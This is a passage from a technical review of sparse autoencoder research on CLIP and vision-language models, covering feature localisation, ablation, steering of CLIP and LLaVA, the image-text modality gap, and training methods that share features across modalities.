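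PatchSAE trains on all tokens and averages the loss over them, so the CLS token, the only one CLIP uses to classify, accounts for about 0.5% of the loss. The dictionary is therefore fitted mostly to patch tokens. After layer 11, these tokens can affect the classification only through the one remaining attention layer, so a feature that fires in a clear region of the image may never affect it.

### The patch that fires and the patch that matters

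By layer 11, attention has copied information between tokens eleven times. Suppose a photograph shows pills spilled on a floor, and a feature's encoder gives 0.1 on a patch of bare floor, too little to count as active. If the encoder gives 2 on a pill patch, and attention adds half of that patch's content to the floor token, the floor token's value rises to 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.1. The feature now fires on the floor patch because of the pills, but someone looking at the activation map would see only floor there.

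Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a real feature much like this one in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. They trained Matryoshka SAEs at each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14 and looked for the patches that cause a feature to fire. Their preferred method, AttnLRP, starts from the feature's strength on one token and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs that contributed. This gives every image patch a score, and the map of these scores is the feature's *effective receptive field*. The feature, which they labelled "despair", peaks on a patch of floor, but its receptive field lies on spilled pills. It fires only when the pills appear with a frowning face.

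To test the method, Han and colleagues started from a blank image, restored patches in order of the method's scores, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. It recovered much faster than when they ordered patches by how strongly the feature fired on them, though the gain was modest for features that already fired on the right object. Mostly blank images are unlike CLIP's training images, but this problem affects both orderings.

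They also examined the first 100 features at each layer by hand, counting those whose strongest patches did not match the receptive field. Before layer 9 there were few, and all of them fire only on the CLS token, which has no location in the image. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where the mismatched features were for abstract or composite ideas such as "three" and "knight in armour". With 100 features per layer, the sampling error on that peak is about seven percentage points either way. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because a Matryoshka SAE trains its first features to reconstruct the activation without the others, which tends to make them general.

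*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much worse result for CLIP. Kravets, Li and colleagues connected three image encoders to Gemma 2, a Google language model, and trained the connecting layer so that an existing SAE for Gemma, with labelled features, could describe image tokens. They took photographs with boxes drawn around the objects and found each image's three strongest features. Where a feature's label named an object in the picture, they checked whether the token on which the feature fired most strongly lay inside that object's box. It did in 93% of cases with DINOv2 and 70% with I-JEPA, both trained without captions, and in 20% with CLIP.

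The chance that a randomly chosen patch falls inside the box equals the fraction of the image the box covers, so 20% may not be far above chance. Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's low score to its training, which rewards a good summary of the whole image but doesn't reward patch tokens for continuing to describe their own patches. CLIP's score rose with larger language models but stayed well below DINOv2's. The test reads CLIP through a connecting layer and a language model, so we can't use it to determine how many of PatchSAE's maps are wrong. It does suggest that the single strongest patch is weak evidence of where an object is.

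### Removing a class's features

To test whether CLIP uses the features, Lim and colleagues replace its vectors at layer 11 with the SAE's reconstruction, run the last layer as usual, and classify ImageNet images zero-shot. They can set any of the features to zero before decoding. CLIP alone classifies 68.25% of images correctly. With the SAE, accuracy is 64.82% when all features are kept and 0.1% when all are set to zero.

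The drop of 3.4 points comes from reconstruction error. A footnote mentions adding a "reconstruction score" back in, but if this score were the error, keeping all features would restore exactly 68.25%. The drop is odd because, in a separate check, the same kind of substitution slightly lowered CLIP's contrastive loss, from 1.962 to 1.885. That loss only measures how well CLIP tells apart the captions in one batch, which is probably easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, many of them similar.

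We should expect the 0.1% from any SAE. With no features, every image has the same vectors, so CLIP always gives the same answer and is right for one class in 1,000. The more informative tests remove some features and keep the rest. For each class, Lim and colleagues rank features by class-level activation on the training images, then either remove the top $k$ from test images of that class or keep only those $k$. Removing the top $k$ lowers accuracy sharply, and more so as $k$ grows. Removing $k$ random features, or the $k$ most active across the whole dataset, has little or no effect until $k$ is large.

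Random features are a weak control because a token activates only about 149 of the 49,152 features. A random set of 100 includes on average 0.3 that are active on a given token, so removing the set changes almost nothing. The dataset-level features are a better control because they are active on many images. Removing them probably shifts all images in much the same way, which leaves the ranking of classes unchanged. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that the last layer uses class-specific information and that the SAE concentrates much of it in a few features.

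The tests that keep only the top $k$ features are harder to interpret because the image's true class determines which features stay. An image of a hen keeps the features typical of hens, so the mask itself reveals the class. High accuracy in this setting shows that the features can identify the class, but CLIP could not reach that accuracy on an unlabelled image.

### Steering CLIP's own output

Forcing a feature on, known as *steering*, tests what the feature does by itself. Joseph and colleagues did this systematically for CLIP ViT-B/32. They compared each image with 5,000 words through CLIP's text encoder and turned the similarities into probabilities that sum to 1. Then they set one feature to a fixed strength on every token and computed the probabilities again. If $P_i(v)$ and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ for image $i$ before and after, the feature's *steerability*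 is

$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{v}\left(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\right)^2.$$

The published formula omits the sum over words, but the paper's worked example requires it. If the probability is spread thinly over many words before steering, and steering moves all of it evenly onto $n$ words, the score is about $1/n$. A feature scores close to 1 if steering it makes the model predict "dragon" for every image.

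Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if it scores above 0.10, which corresponds to ten equally likely words. At layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 features passed, and about 100 of these moved all the probability onto a single word. Across the deeper layers, typically 10 to 15% of features passed, about the same share as for CLIP's own neurons. The score doesn't measure whether the words are related to each other or fit the images that activate the feature, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would pass. The team used a steering strength of 150, beyond which nothing more changed. They suggest that features with diffuse effects may have pushed CLIP too far from its normal activations.

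The main advantage of features over neurons is their number. In samples of a quarter of each at layer 11, about 12,000 features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while 192 neurons reached about 50. That is roughly 5 words per 100 features and 26 per 100 neurons. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular word is therefore far more likely to find a feature for it than a neuron, even though each feature adds fewer new words on average.

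Switching features off can also improve CLIP on tasks where it relies on the wrong cue. In the CelebA test, CLIP classifies celebrity portraits as male or female, and hair colour skews its answers. Joseph and colleagues found the features that fire more on blond people and set them to zero. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour rose from 77.78% to 81.11%. It reached 86.67% under a looser tuning rule that let the other groups lose up to four points. Removing random features gave at most 78.89%, and removing neurons chosen in the same way gave at most 80.56%.

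The published percentages all fit a worst group of 180 pictures, so the stricter gain is six pictures and the looser one is 16. The team also reports the best result across up to five SAEs and 12 layers, but tried the neurons only once per layer. The looser gain is probably too large for the extra SAE attempts to explain all of it.

In the Waterbirds test, CLIP has to tell water birds from land birds when some appear against the wrong background. The strict rule helped much less on this test, raising accuracy on the worst group from 22.43% to 24.61%. The main table lists an overall accuracy of 71.95% beside that figure, but the appendix shows that the two come from different SAEs. The SAE with the higher overall accuracy did slightly worse than CLIP on the worst group. The looser rule raised worst-group accuracy to 36.6%.

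The clearest gain was against *typographic attacks*, in which someone writes a false label such as "tiger" on a picture to mislead CLIP. Joseph and colleagues removed 495 features that fire on such writing, about 1% of the dictionary. Accuracy on three sets of attacked images rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix, an existing method that adds a trained token to the class text, did slightly better on two of the three sets. Combining the two methods gave 88% accuracy on the third set, better than either alone.

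### Steering LLaVA through one feature

LLaVA is a chatbot that reads images through CLIP's image encoder and answers with a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* places an SAE with 65,536 features between the two. The researchers set one feature to a chosen value on every image token, decoded, and passed the result to the unchanged language model. Shown a white image and asked for a short love poem, LLaVA wrote about the colour white. As the researchers increased the value of a pencil feature, the poem took on the attributes of a pencil and eventually was only about pencils.

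Setting a feature to a negative value suppresses its concept. When a knife feature was turned down, LLaVA first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the strawberries and the cutting board. A negative value goes further than switching the feature off by setting it to zero, because it subtracts the knife direction from every token, including those that never contained it.

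To measure the effect of steering, the researchers set each of 1,000 features in turn to 100 and asked LLaVA to name the content of an image in one word. They then used CLIP to compare that word with the 16 images that activate the feature most. With a white image as input, steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. By the same measure, an ImageNet picture has an average similarity of 0.185 to a random class name and 0.283 to its correct name.

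The gain of 0.047 is about 48% of the range between those reference values (0.047/0.098). The paper describes it as a gain of about 22% within that range, but 22% is the increase relative to the starting value (0.047/0.212), so the result is stronger than the paper's wording suggests. Steering ten features on 1,000 ImageNet photographs raised similarity from 0.211 to 0.263, about 53% of the range.

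In both tests, the researchers used the first features in the dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE. All of these came from the innermost group of 4,096 features, which tend to be the most general, so the averages may not hold for the other 61,440.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tested every feature of an SAE of the same kind and size. They labelled each one with the best match from a list of 1,197 visual concepts and used the quality of the match as an interpretability score. For steerability, they compared the label with LLaVA's one-word answer when that feature was turned up on a white image. Splitting both scores at their averages gave four groups:

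| | Weakly steerable | Strongly steerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Less interpretable** | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| **More interpretable** | 19.87% | 18.84% |

Among the more interpretable features, 49% steer strongly, against 41% of the others. If the two properties were unrelated, 17% of all features would be in the bottom right cell, which is only slightly below the actual 18.84%. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that a feature can steer LLaVA towards that label. Wrong labels may partly explain this, because they make a feature look weakly steerable even if it reliably produces the concept it really represents. Because the cut-offs are averages, the 18.84% doesn't mean that about a fifth of features are good enough for some purpose.

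The main results of both studies don't rule out that any large disturbance would change LLaVA's answer. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*. They added one feature's decoder direction to every token of a white image in two newer chatbots, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, and asked each model what it saw. Random directions of the same length produced much worse descriptions of the features, so the effect depends on the direction and not only on the size of the disturbance.

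Steering can also correct mistakes in descriptions based on top images. One feature's top images show birds on flowering branches, and a model shown those images described the feature as a perched bird. Under steering, the model described dense, thin branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 features for which the two methods gave very different descriptions. With heatmaps marking where the feature fired, the descriptions from top images mistook a background for an animal in 125 cases. The rate across the whole dictionary is probably much lower, since the methods disagreed most on these features.

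### Changing one object and leaving the rest

Most of these experiments steer all tokens at once. Kravets and colleagues set a harder task: remove or replace one object in a photograph and leave the rest of the scene alone. They used 100 photographs in which the object filled between 2% and 30% of the picture. A language model judged whether the new description had changed the object, and whether it had invented details that were not in the image. The table gives the number of clean successes, successes with invented details, and failures:

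| SAE and image encoder | Tokens steered | Remove | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE from the LLaVA experiments, CLIP | All | 11 / 84 / 5 | 8 / 49 / 43 |
| SAE from the LLaVA experiments, CLIP | Object only | 24 / 23 / 53 | 23 / 14 / 63 |
| PatchSAE, CLIP | Object only | 5 / 55 / 40 | 34 / 31 / 35 |
| Language-model SAE, CLIP | Object only | 18 / 4 / 78 | 7 / 4 / 89 |
| Language-model SAE, DINOv2 | Object only | 47 / 49 / 4 | 59 / 28 / 13 |

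Steering every token nearly always removes the object from the description, but usually changes the rest of the scene too. Steering only the object's patches removes the object without changing the rest more than twice as often, but fails to remove it ten times as often. Kravets and colleagues rank steering every token higher on removal because their mean score gives half credit to descriptions with invented details. Someone who needs an accurate description would prefer steering only the object's patches.

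Their own method, which steers with the language model's labelled features, works well with DINOv2 and poorly with CLIP. This fits the earlier finding that CLIP's patch tokens often describe something elsewhere in the picture. If information about a cat has spread to other tokens, changing the patches that show the cat is not enough. One qualification to PatchSAE's results is that Lim and colleagues designed it to explain classifications, and Kravets and colleagues adapted it for steering.

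Even with DINOv2, the language model invented details in half of the successful removals. Subtracting a cat leaves altered tokens where the cat was, and the language model still has to describe them. In one case it described a person on the couch. Replacing an object instead of removing it gives the model a definite object to describe, and this produced more clean results.

Steering can also change whether a model answers. *Dr. No* (2026) uses features inside a vision-language model to make it decline questions that the image can't answer. The trade-off is that a model that declines more often may also refuse questions it would have answered correctly.

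### Steering to classify better

*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried to improve CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by steering it without labels or a chosen concept. The method amplifies all the features that are active on an image and adds the resulting change to CLIP's CLS vector. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 61.07% to 64.52% with ViT-B/32. It rose by 0.9 points on bird species and by 1.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

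Replacing the original vector with the SAE's reconstruction lowered accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 56.64% to 36.33%, a far larger loss than PatchSAE caused on ImageNet.

It is less clear that the features matter. Chatzoudis and colleagues show that the steered vector equals

$$x + \alpha\,(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + \alpha\,(\hat{x} - x),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of steering and $b_{\text{pre}}$, the SAE's offset, is close to the average activation. The middle term moves the image away from the average, which exaggerates whatever is distinctive about it. The last term is the SAE's reconstruction error. A perfect SAE would make the last term zero, and then one could compute the whole result from the average activation without any SAE. The gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that individual features are useful for classification.

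The formula does explain when the method fails. Its error term grows with the FVU, so steering should do harm where the SAE reconstructs badly. With one SAE trained on three datasets, ViT-B/32's accuracy rose 3.6 points on CIFAR-100, where the FVU was about 0.21, and fell 3.0 points on birds, where the FVU was about 1.93. On aircraft, which were not in this SAE's training data, accuracy fell from 24.87% to 18.57%. Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore skip steering for any image whose FVU is above a threshold, which restored the original accuracy on aircraft. On satellite images, however, the strictest threshold still allowed steering on 54% of images and left accuracy 1.2 points below CLIP's own.

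They also estimated how much the method could improve by amplifying only the features relevant to the task. For each test image, they found similar images, used the true labels to separate the majority class from the rest, and steered towards the features typical of the majority. This raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 21.4 points. They conclude that the best features for reconstructing an image are often not the best for classifying it, and that the difficulty is selecting the right ones. But the same procedure applied to CLIP's ordinary vectors, without an SAE, raised accuracy by 20.2 points, and on Tiny-ImageNet it beat the SAE version with both encoders, so most of the improvement seems to come from the labelled neighbours.

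## Features shared by images and text

In SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of both images and text, researchers more often find features that respond to only one *modality*, or kind of input, than features that respond to both, such as a single hen feature that fires for photographs of hens and for captions that mention them. In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) call such a set of features a *split dictionary*, which they define strictly as one where an image and a text never have an active feature in common. Real dictionaries are only mostly split, but even that is surprising because CLIP is trained to bring matching images and captions together.

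### The modality gap

Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues at the Kempner Institute measured the *modality gap*, the separation between image vectors and text vectors. They found that two images or two captions are, on average, much closer to each other than an image is to a caption. Even an ImageNet picture and its correct class name have an average cosine similarity of only 0.283, which corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees.

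CLIP can classify well despite the gap. Suppose every image vector is the sum of a part $c_x$ that depends on the content and a constant part $g_I$, and every text vector is the sum of $c_y$ and another constant, $g_T$. If the constant parts are perpendicular to the content parts, then

$$x \cdot y = c_x \cdot c_y + g_I \cdot g_T.$$

The last term is the same for every pairing, so it never changes which caption scores highest. It also leaves CLIP's training loss unchanged.

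An SAE has to reconstruct the whole vector, including the constant part. Its single offset can supply the average of $g_I$ and $g_T$, but features have to supply the remainder, which points in one direction for images and the opposite direction for text. Some features should therefore be unimodal, meaning that they fire for only one modality. It is harder to explain why features for hens or surfboards are also unimodal.

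### How many features are unimodal

The Kempner Institute team trained BatchTopK SAEs on 600,000 vectors from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. They did this for CLIP, SigLIP, its successor SigLIP 2, and AIMv2, and gave each feature a *modality score*:

$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[z_i]}.$$

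A score of 1 means the feature is active only for images, and 0 means only for text. A feature with an average strength of 0.03 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.75. In all four models, the scores cluster near 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5.

Weighting each feature by its average strength, called its *energy*, makes the split look even sharper. In an SAE on SigLIP 2, 512 of the 4,096 features account for about 99% of the total energy. Across the four models, nearly all the energy belongs to unimodal features.

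These strong features are also the ones that stay stable across seeds. The team also varied the training data, from five images per text to five texts per image. More text produced more text features, but the strongest features stayed much the same, while rare features, such as one for yaks, changed. The split therefore does not result from the seed or the data mixture. It could still come from the training objective, which was the same in every run.

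Some SAEs are trained on only one modality. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that their Matryoshka SAEs transfer better from captions to images than from images to captions. Transfer either way requires some directions that are useful for both modalities, but it doesn't show that those directions mean the same thing in each.

More features appear to be shared if a feature only has to fire once in each modality to count. Kaushik and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 8,192 features on CLIP ViT-B/16 vectors from COCO and recorded which features fired at least once on 10,000 image-caption pairs. About 65% fired for both modalities, 26% for images only and 8% for text only. This is consistent with the modality scores, because a feature that fires on 3,000 images and one caption counts as shared here but has a modality score close to 1.

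Energy can be misleading in the opposite direction. Suppose one feature has a strength of 0.5 on every image because it helps rebuild the constant part. It has as much energy on images as 100 concept features that each fire at 0.5 on 1% of them, although it carries no information about what any picture shows. The energy-weighted result may therefore reflect the size of the modality gap more than how CLIP represents concepts.

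### How unimodal features can connect the modalities

Two features that never fire on the same kind of input can still contribute to the similarity of an image and its caption, as long as their directions overlap. Leaving out the SAE's offset, the inner product of a rebuilt image vector and a rebuilt text vector is

$$\hat{x}\cdot\hat{y} = \sum_i \sum_j z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\, (d_i \cdot d_j).$$

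If a hen feature for images and a hen feature for text both have a strength of 1, and the cosine similarity of their directions is 0.5, the pair adds 0.5 to the similarity between the image and the caption. The *bridge score* from the Kempner Institute is the average of this contribution over matching images and captions. One feature often has high scores with many others. For example, an image feature for surfboards has high scores with a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

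The bridge score doesn't subtract what the same two features contribute to mismatched pairs. Two features that fire on nearly everything could score highly without helping CLIP pick the right caption, so a high score is better evidence of a semantic link when both features are rare.

The team also tested whether unimodal features encode only whether an input is an image or a text. They projected images and texts onto each feature's direction and measured how well the projections separated the two. Many directions did barely better than guessing, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, but the strongest features were often close to perfect.

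A feature whose direction is nearly neutral between images and text can still fire for only one of them because of the SAE's cut-off. Suppose the inner products with a direction range from 0 to 0.28 for images and from 0.02 to 0.32 for captions, and the SAE keeps only values above 0.3. The feature then fires only for captions, although the two ranges are almost the same. The team calls this the *SAE projection effect*. If it is common, the modality score exaggerates how separately CLIP represents the two modalities.

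### Is the training objective to blame?

Kaushik and colleagues attribute the split at least partly to training SAEs on reconstruction alone. They prove that a split dictionary can be turned into a better-aligned one under two assumptions. Every matching image and caption must have an inner product above some positive number $c$, and the split dictionary must reconstruct every vector from at most $K$ features with non-negative strengths. A larger dictionary then exists that needs at most $K+1$ features per vector and in which each image shares at least one active feature with its caption.

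A two-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let the image direction for "hen" be (1, 0) and the text direction be (0.5, 0.87), and let an image and its caption each contain only a hen. In the split dictionary, each vector uses its own feature, so the two codes share no active features. If the direction (0, 1) is added, the text vector can be written as 0.5 times the image direction plus 0.87 times the new one. With this code, the image and the caption both activate the first feature.

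In general, a matching image and text have embeddings with a positive inner product. This inner product is a sum over pairs of image and text features, so at least one image direction must overlap with a text direction. The proof splits that text direction into a part along the image direction and a remainder, and adds the remainder to the dictionary.

This can add one direction for every matching pair in the data. The main experiments use CC3M, about three million captioned web images, so a dictionary of 8,192 features could in principle grow by millions. Pairs that involve the same two features can reuse an added direction, which should keep the actual number much lower. But the remainder need not match any concept, and the overlap between the two codes may be tiny. The theorem shows that CLIP's geometry doesn't force a split, but not that a shared dictionary of the same size would describe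 CLIP equally well.

The example also shows why training an ordinary SAE would favor the split dictionary. It reconstructs the text vector with one feature instead of the two that the shared dictionary needs. When the number of active features is limited, using a second feature here leaves one fewer for the rest of the caption.

### Different directions for the same concept

In the plane example, the image and text directions for "hen" were 60 degrees apart. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that this is roughly what happens in CLIP. In their model, an image and its caption contain the same concepts in the same amounts, $z_i$, but each concept may have one direction in images and another in text:

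$$x = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i.$$

To compare image and text features, researchers trained separate SAEs on the image and text vectors of four models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, and looked for features that tended to fire on the same COCO image-caption pairs. Features that fired together more often had more similar directions, but even when the correlation was 0.8 or more, the directions usually differed clearly.

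Features that fire together might still represent different things, such as surfboards and waves. To check this, Lee and colleagues took 65 human-labelled object categories from COCO and found the image feature and the text feature that best picked out each one. The directions of the two features had an average cosine similarity of 0.489, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. Retraining an SAE also changes its directions somewhat, but the image-text pairs differed more than pairs from two image SAEs or two text SAEs.

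If this is right, an SAE trained on both modalities should split its features by modality. Lee and colleagues prove that an SAE with enough features reconstructs best by giving each direction its own feature, while one with too few merges directions that are close in angle, whether or not they represent the same concept. The proofs assume that only one feature is active per input and that two concepts hardly ever occur together, but a typical photograph contains several concepts.

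They also prove that a modality gap implies that at least one concept has different directions in images and text. This result depends heavily on their model having no component that belongs to only one modality. If all image vectors share a constant component that text vectors lack, there can be a gap even when every concept has the same direction in both modalities.

### Shared concepts plus a modality bias

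In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that most concepts are shared and that a few strong unimodal features produce the gap between image and text embeddings. They assume that a shared concept has the same average squared strength in images and in text, and they reward the SAE slightly for giving matching images and captions similar codes. They use a matching-pursuit SAE, which picks features one at a time and tends to learn more shared features even without this reward.

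With the reward, most features fire for both modalities at moderate strength. A few much stronger features fire for only one modality and behave like the constants $g_I$ and $g_T$. Removing all the unimodal features nearly closes the gap between the image and text vectors. An older method, which shifts the two averages together, leaves the vectors clearly separate, so the gap is not only a constant. Some of the unimodal features seem to describe real differences between the modalities, such as badly cropped images or patterns of names in captions.

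Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that shared features carry the *entire* alignment between images and captions, against the Kempner Institute's account of bridges between unimodal ones. Their numbers support a weaker claim. They compute how much of the alignment comes from shared features relative to unimodal ones:

| Model | Ordinary SAE | With alignment reward |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 |
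| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 16.02 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 8.74 | 16.58 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 | 1.48 |

The increase is more than tenfold only for CLIP ViT-B/32, although the paper describes it as more than tenfold across models. For the others, it is a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. Even with the reward, SigLIP 2 has a ratio of 1.48, so unimodal features still account for about 40% of its alignment. Removing unimodal features hardly affects retrieval in five of the six models, where the measure of lost recall is at most 0.021, compared with 0.125 for CLIP ViT-B/32. All these tests use the SAE's reconstructions, so they miss whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

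### What would settle it

An SAE can get shared concepts wrong even when each concept has a single direction across images and text, so a split dictionary doesn't settle whether the directions differ. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which they knew the true directions. When shared concepts had identical directions in both modalities, the ordinary SAE matched the true pattern of activations with an accuracy of 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the SAE trained with the alignment reward. When the directions differed, both reached about 0.82.

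Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that an ordinary SAE handled identical directions well. The results probably differ because their artificial vectors contain only shared concepts, whereas those of Dhimoïla and colleagues also contain concepts specific to one modality. If so, such concepts may be part of why an ordinary SAE fails, and CLIP's vectors almost certainly contain some.

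Suppose a concept's image and text directions have cosine similarity $\rho$, and an SAE replaces them with one direction halfway between. Lee and colleagues show that the SAE then loses $(1-\rho)/2$ of the concept's squared strength. This loss is zero when the two directions are the same, and about a quarter at the measured average similarity of 0.489.

Dhimoïla and colleagues report that the reward only slightly reduced the variance explained, from 85.9% to 83.7% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and by 1.2 percentage points or less for the other models. But they chose the strongest reward that kept this drop below five points, so the drop was guaranteed to be small. A more convincing test would increase the reward until nearly all object features were shared and then measure the error.

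The 61-degree angle may be partly an artifact of the SAEs. An SAE trained only on photographs might mix the hen direction with grass, feathers and other things common in photographs of hens, while an SAE trained on captions would mix it with other things. Comparing two image SAEs doesn't rule this out, because both would make the same mistake. A test without SAEs could take the average vector of images with a hen, subtract the average vector of similar images without one, and do the same for captions. If the two differences pointed the same way, much of the measured angle would come from the SAEs.

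This evidence doesn't seem to favor any single account, because the accounts overlap. Even modest differences in direction would make the reconstruction objective favor splitting features that a small penalty could merge again.

### Training on matching pairs

An ordinary SAE never learns which caption belongs to which image. Kaushik and colleagues give it this information through a *group-sparse* penalty on the codes $z$ and $w$ of a matching pair:

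$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}} = \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}.$$

The penalty is lower when an image and its caption share a feature: it is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, if both activate the same feature at strength 1, and 1 + 1 = 2 if they activate different ones. The SAE also has a separate offset for each modality, so features no longer have to reconstruct the constant part of the gap between modalities. In the full version, training blocks the same random 20% of features for both members of a pair, so both can activate only features from the same remaining set.

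To test the codes, Kaushik and colleagues classified images by comparing their codes with those of class names. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 30.3% with an ordinary TopK SAE to 37.3% with the full method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it rose from 65.7% to 84.2%. CLIP's own vectors reach 68.6% and 91.6%, so the codes still lack much of the alignment. On SigLIP 2, the ordinary SAE already scored 91.8% on CIFAR-10, and the full method scored slightly lower, at 90.6%.

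For CLIP on COCO, the number of shared features rose from 5,364 to 6,909, mainly because image-only features fell from 2,118 to 603. For SigLIP 2 on CC3M, the number of shared features more than doubled, from 3,206 to 6,972. Most of this increase came from previously dead features, as unimodal features fell only from 3,824 to 3,441.

Lee and colleagues prefer to let the directions differ. They train one SAE on images and another on text, each half as wide, and then renumber the text features so that each has the same number as the image feature it most often fires with. They compared this with the other methods on CLIP ViT-B/32. The retrieval columns show how often the right match on COCO came first:

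| Method | Squared error on COCO | Image to caption | Caption to image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| With alignment reward | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| With group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Two SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Matching two SAEs more than doubles retrieval performance without increasing the error. The group-sparse penalty is slightly better at classification but raises the error by about 17%. The higher error is consistent with the claim that the directions differ but doesn't prove it, because the penalty also shrinks the codes of features that are already shared. The alignment reward doesn't help here. Lee and colleagues used TopK SAEs and compared the codes directly, while Dhimoïla and colleagues used matching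 pursuit and tested reconstructed vectors, so the reward's benefit may depend on its original setting.

The matching gives every live feature a partner, even features for cropping faults or caption style that have no real counterpart in the other modality. Two features with the same number therefore may not represent the same concept.

*VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) keeps one set of features but gives each feature separate directions for images and text. It first aligns the image and text vectors explicitly using cosine similarity, then activates features according to their distance from the input. Two inputs that lie close together have similar distances to any third point, so they should activate similar features. Separate decoders rebuild the image and text vectors. The paper reports better zero-shot classification with CLIP-type models and fewer invented details from models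 such as LLaVA. The method doesn't need a concept to have the same direction in both modalities, so its success wouldn't show that concepts share a direction.

Rewarding similar codes can also produce features that are shared but useless. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that an SAE can minimise the squared difference between two codes by never using its shared features, and can maximise their cosine similarity by making those features constant. A count of shared features therefore means little without a check that they vary with the content. The paper's SAE has separate groups of features for images, for text and for both, and reserves some of the allowed active features for the shared group.

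### Building sparsity into CLIP

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) train a new CLIP whose own output is sparse. They make the final projection 72 times wider than usual, with 55,296 outputs, and add a ReLU that sets negative values to zero. They use no decoder or reconstruction loss.

Requiring features to be non-negative discourages them from splitting into image-only and text-only sets. Two non-negative vectors have an inner product of zero if they share no active features, and a positive one otherwise. If images and text never shared features, every pair would score zero and CLIP couldn't distinguish right captions from wrong ones. Training therefore has to make matching pairs share features. It also lowers the scores of wrong pairs by reducing their overlap, which favours sparse vectors. Using the Kempner Institute's modality score, Qin and colleagues found that most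 features fire for both modalities.

They trained two sparse versions and an ordinary CLIP of the same size on 2.2 billion image-text pairs:

| | Ordinary | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average of six general classification tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Average of six fine-grained tests | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
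| Right caption ranked first (COCO) | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |
| Right image ranked first (COCO) | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |

The sparse model, with about 365 active features per input, classifies about as well as the ordinary one. Its general average is higher largely because accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.9% on one test of unusually difficult photographs. Retrieval got worse, especially in the sparser version. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because sparse vectors mostly represent an image's main subject, while COCO captions often mention several things.

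Because the features exist throughout training, the team could also track how they develop. Most already responded to both images and text after 1% of training, so they did not start as separate image and text features that later merged. But their meanings kept changing. One feature responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham.

The wider projection adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and 72 was the largest factor that fitted on GPUs with 80 GB of memory. Qin and colleagues don't determine whether the gains in classification come from sparsity or from the extra parameters. Their method also requires training CLIP from scratch, so we can't use it to find which features an existing CLIP model uses.

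## Features arranged from general to specific

A photograph of a hen is also a photograph of a bird and of an animal, so a dictionary could have a feature for each and record which features are more general. People organise concepts this way, and arranging thousands of features like this would make them easier to search. Researchers describe several kinds of SAE as hierarchical, but they don't always mean that the features are arranged from general to specific.

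### Three meanings of "hierarchical"

An SAE with *nested dictionaries* keeps its features in a fixed order and learns to reconstruct each activation several times, each time using more features from the start of the list. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) used the first 2,048 features, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536.

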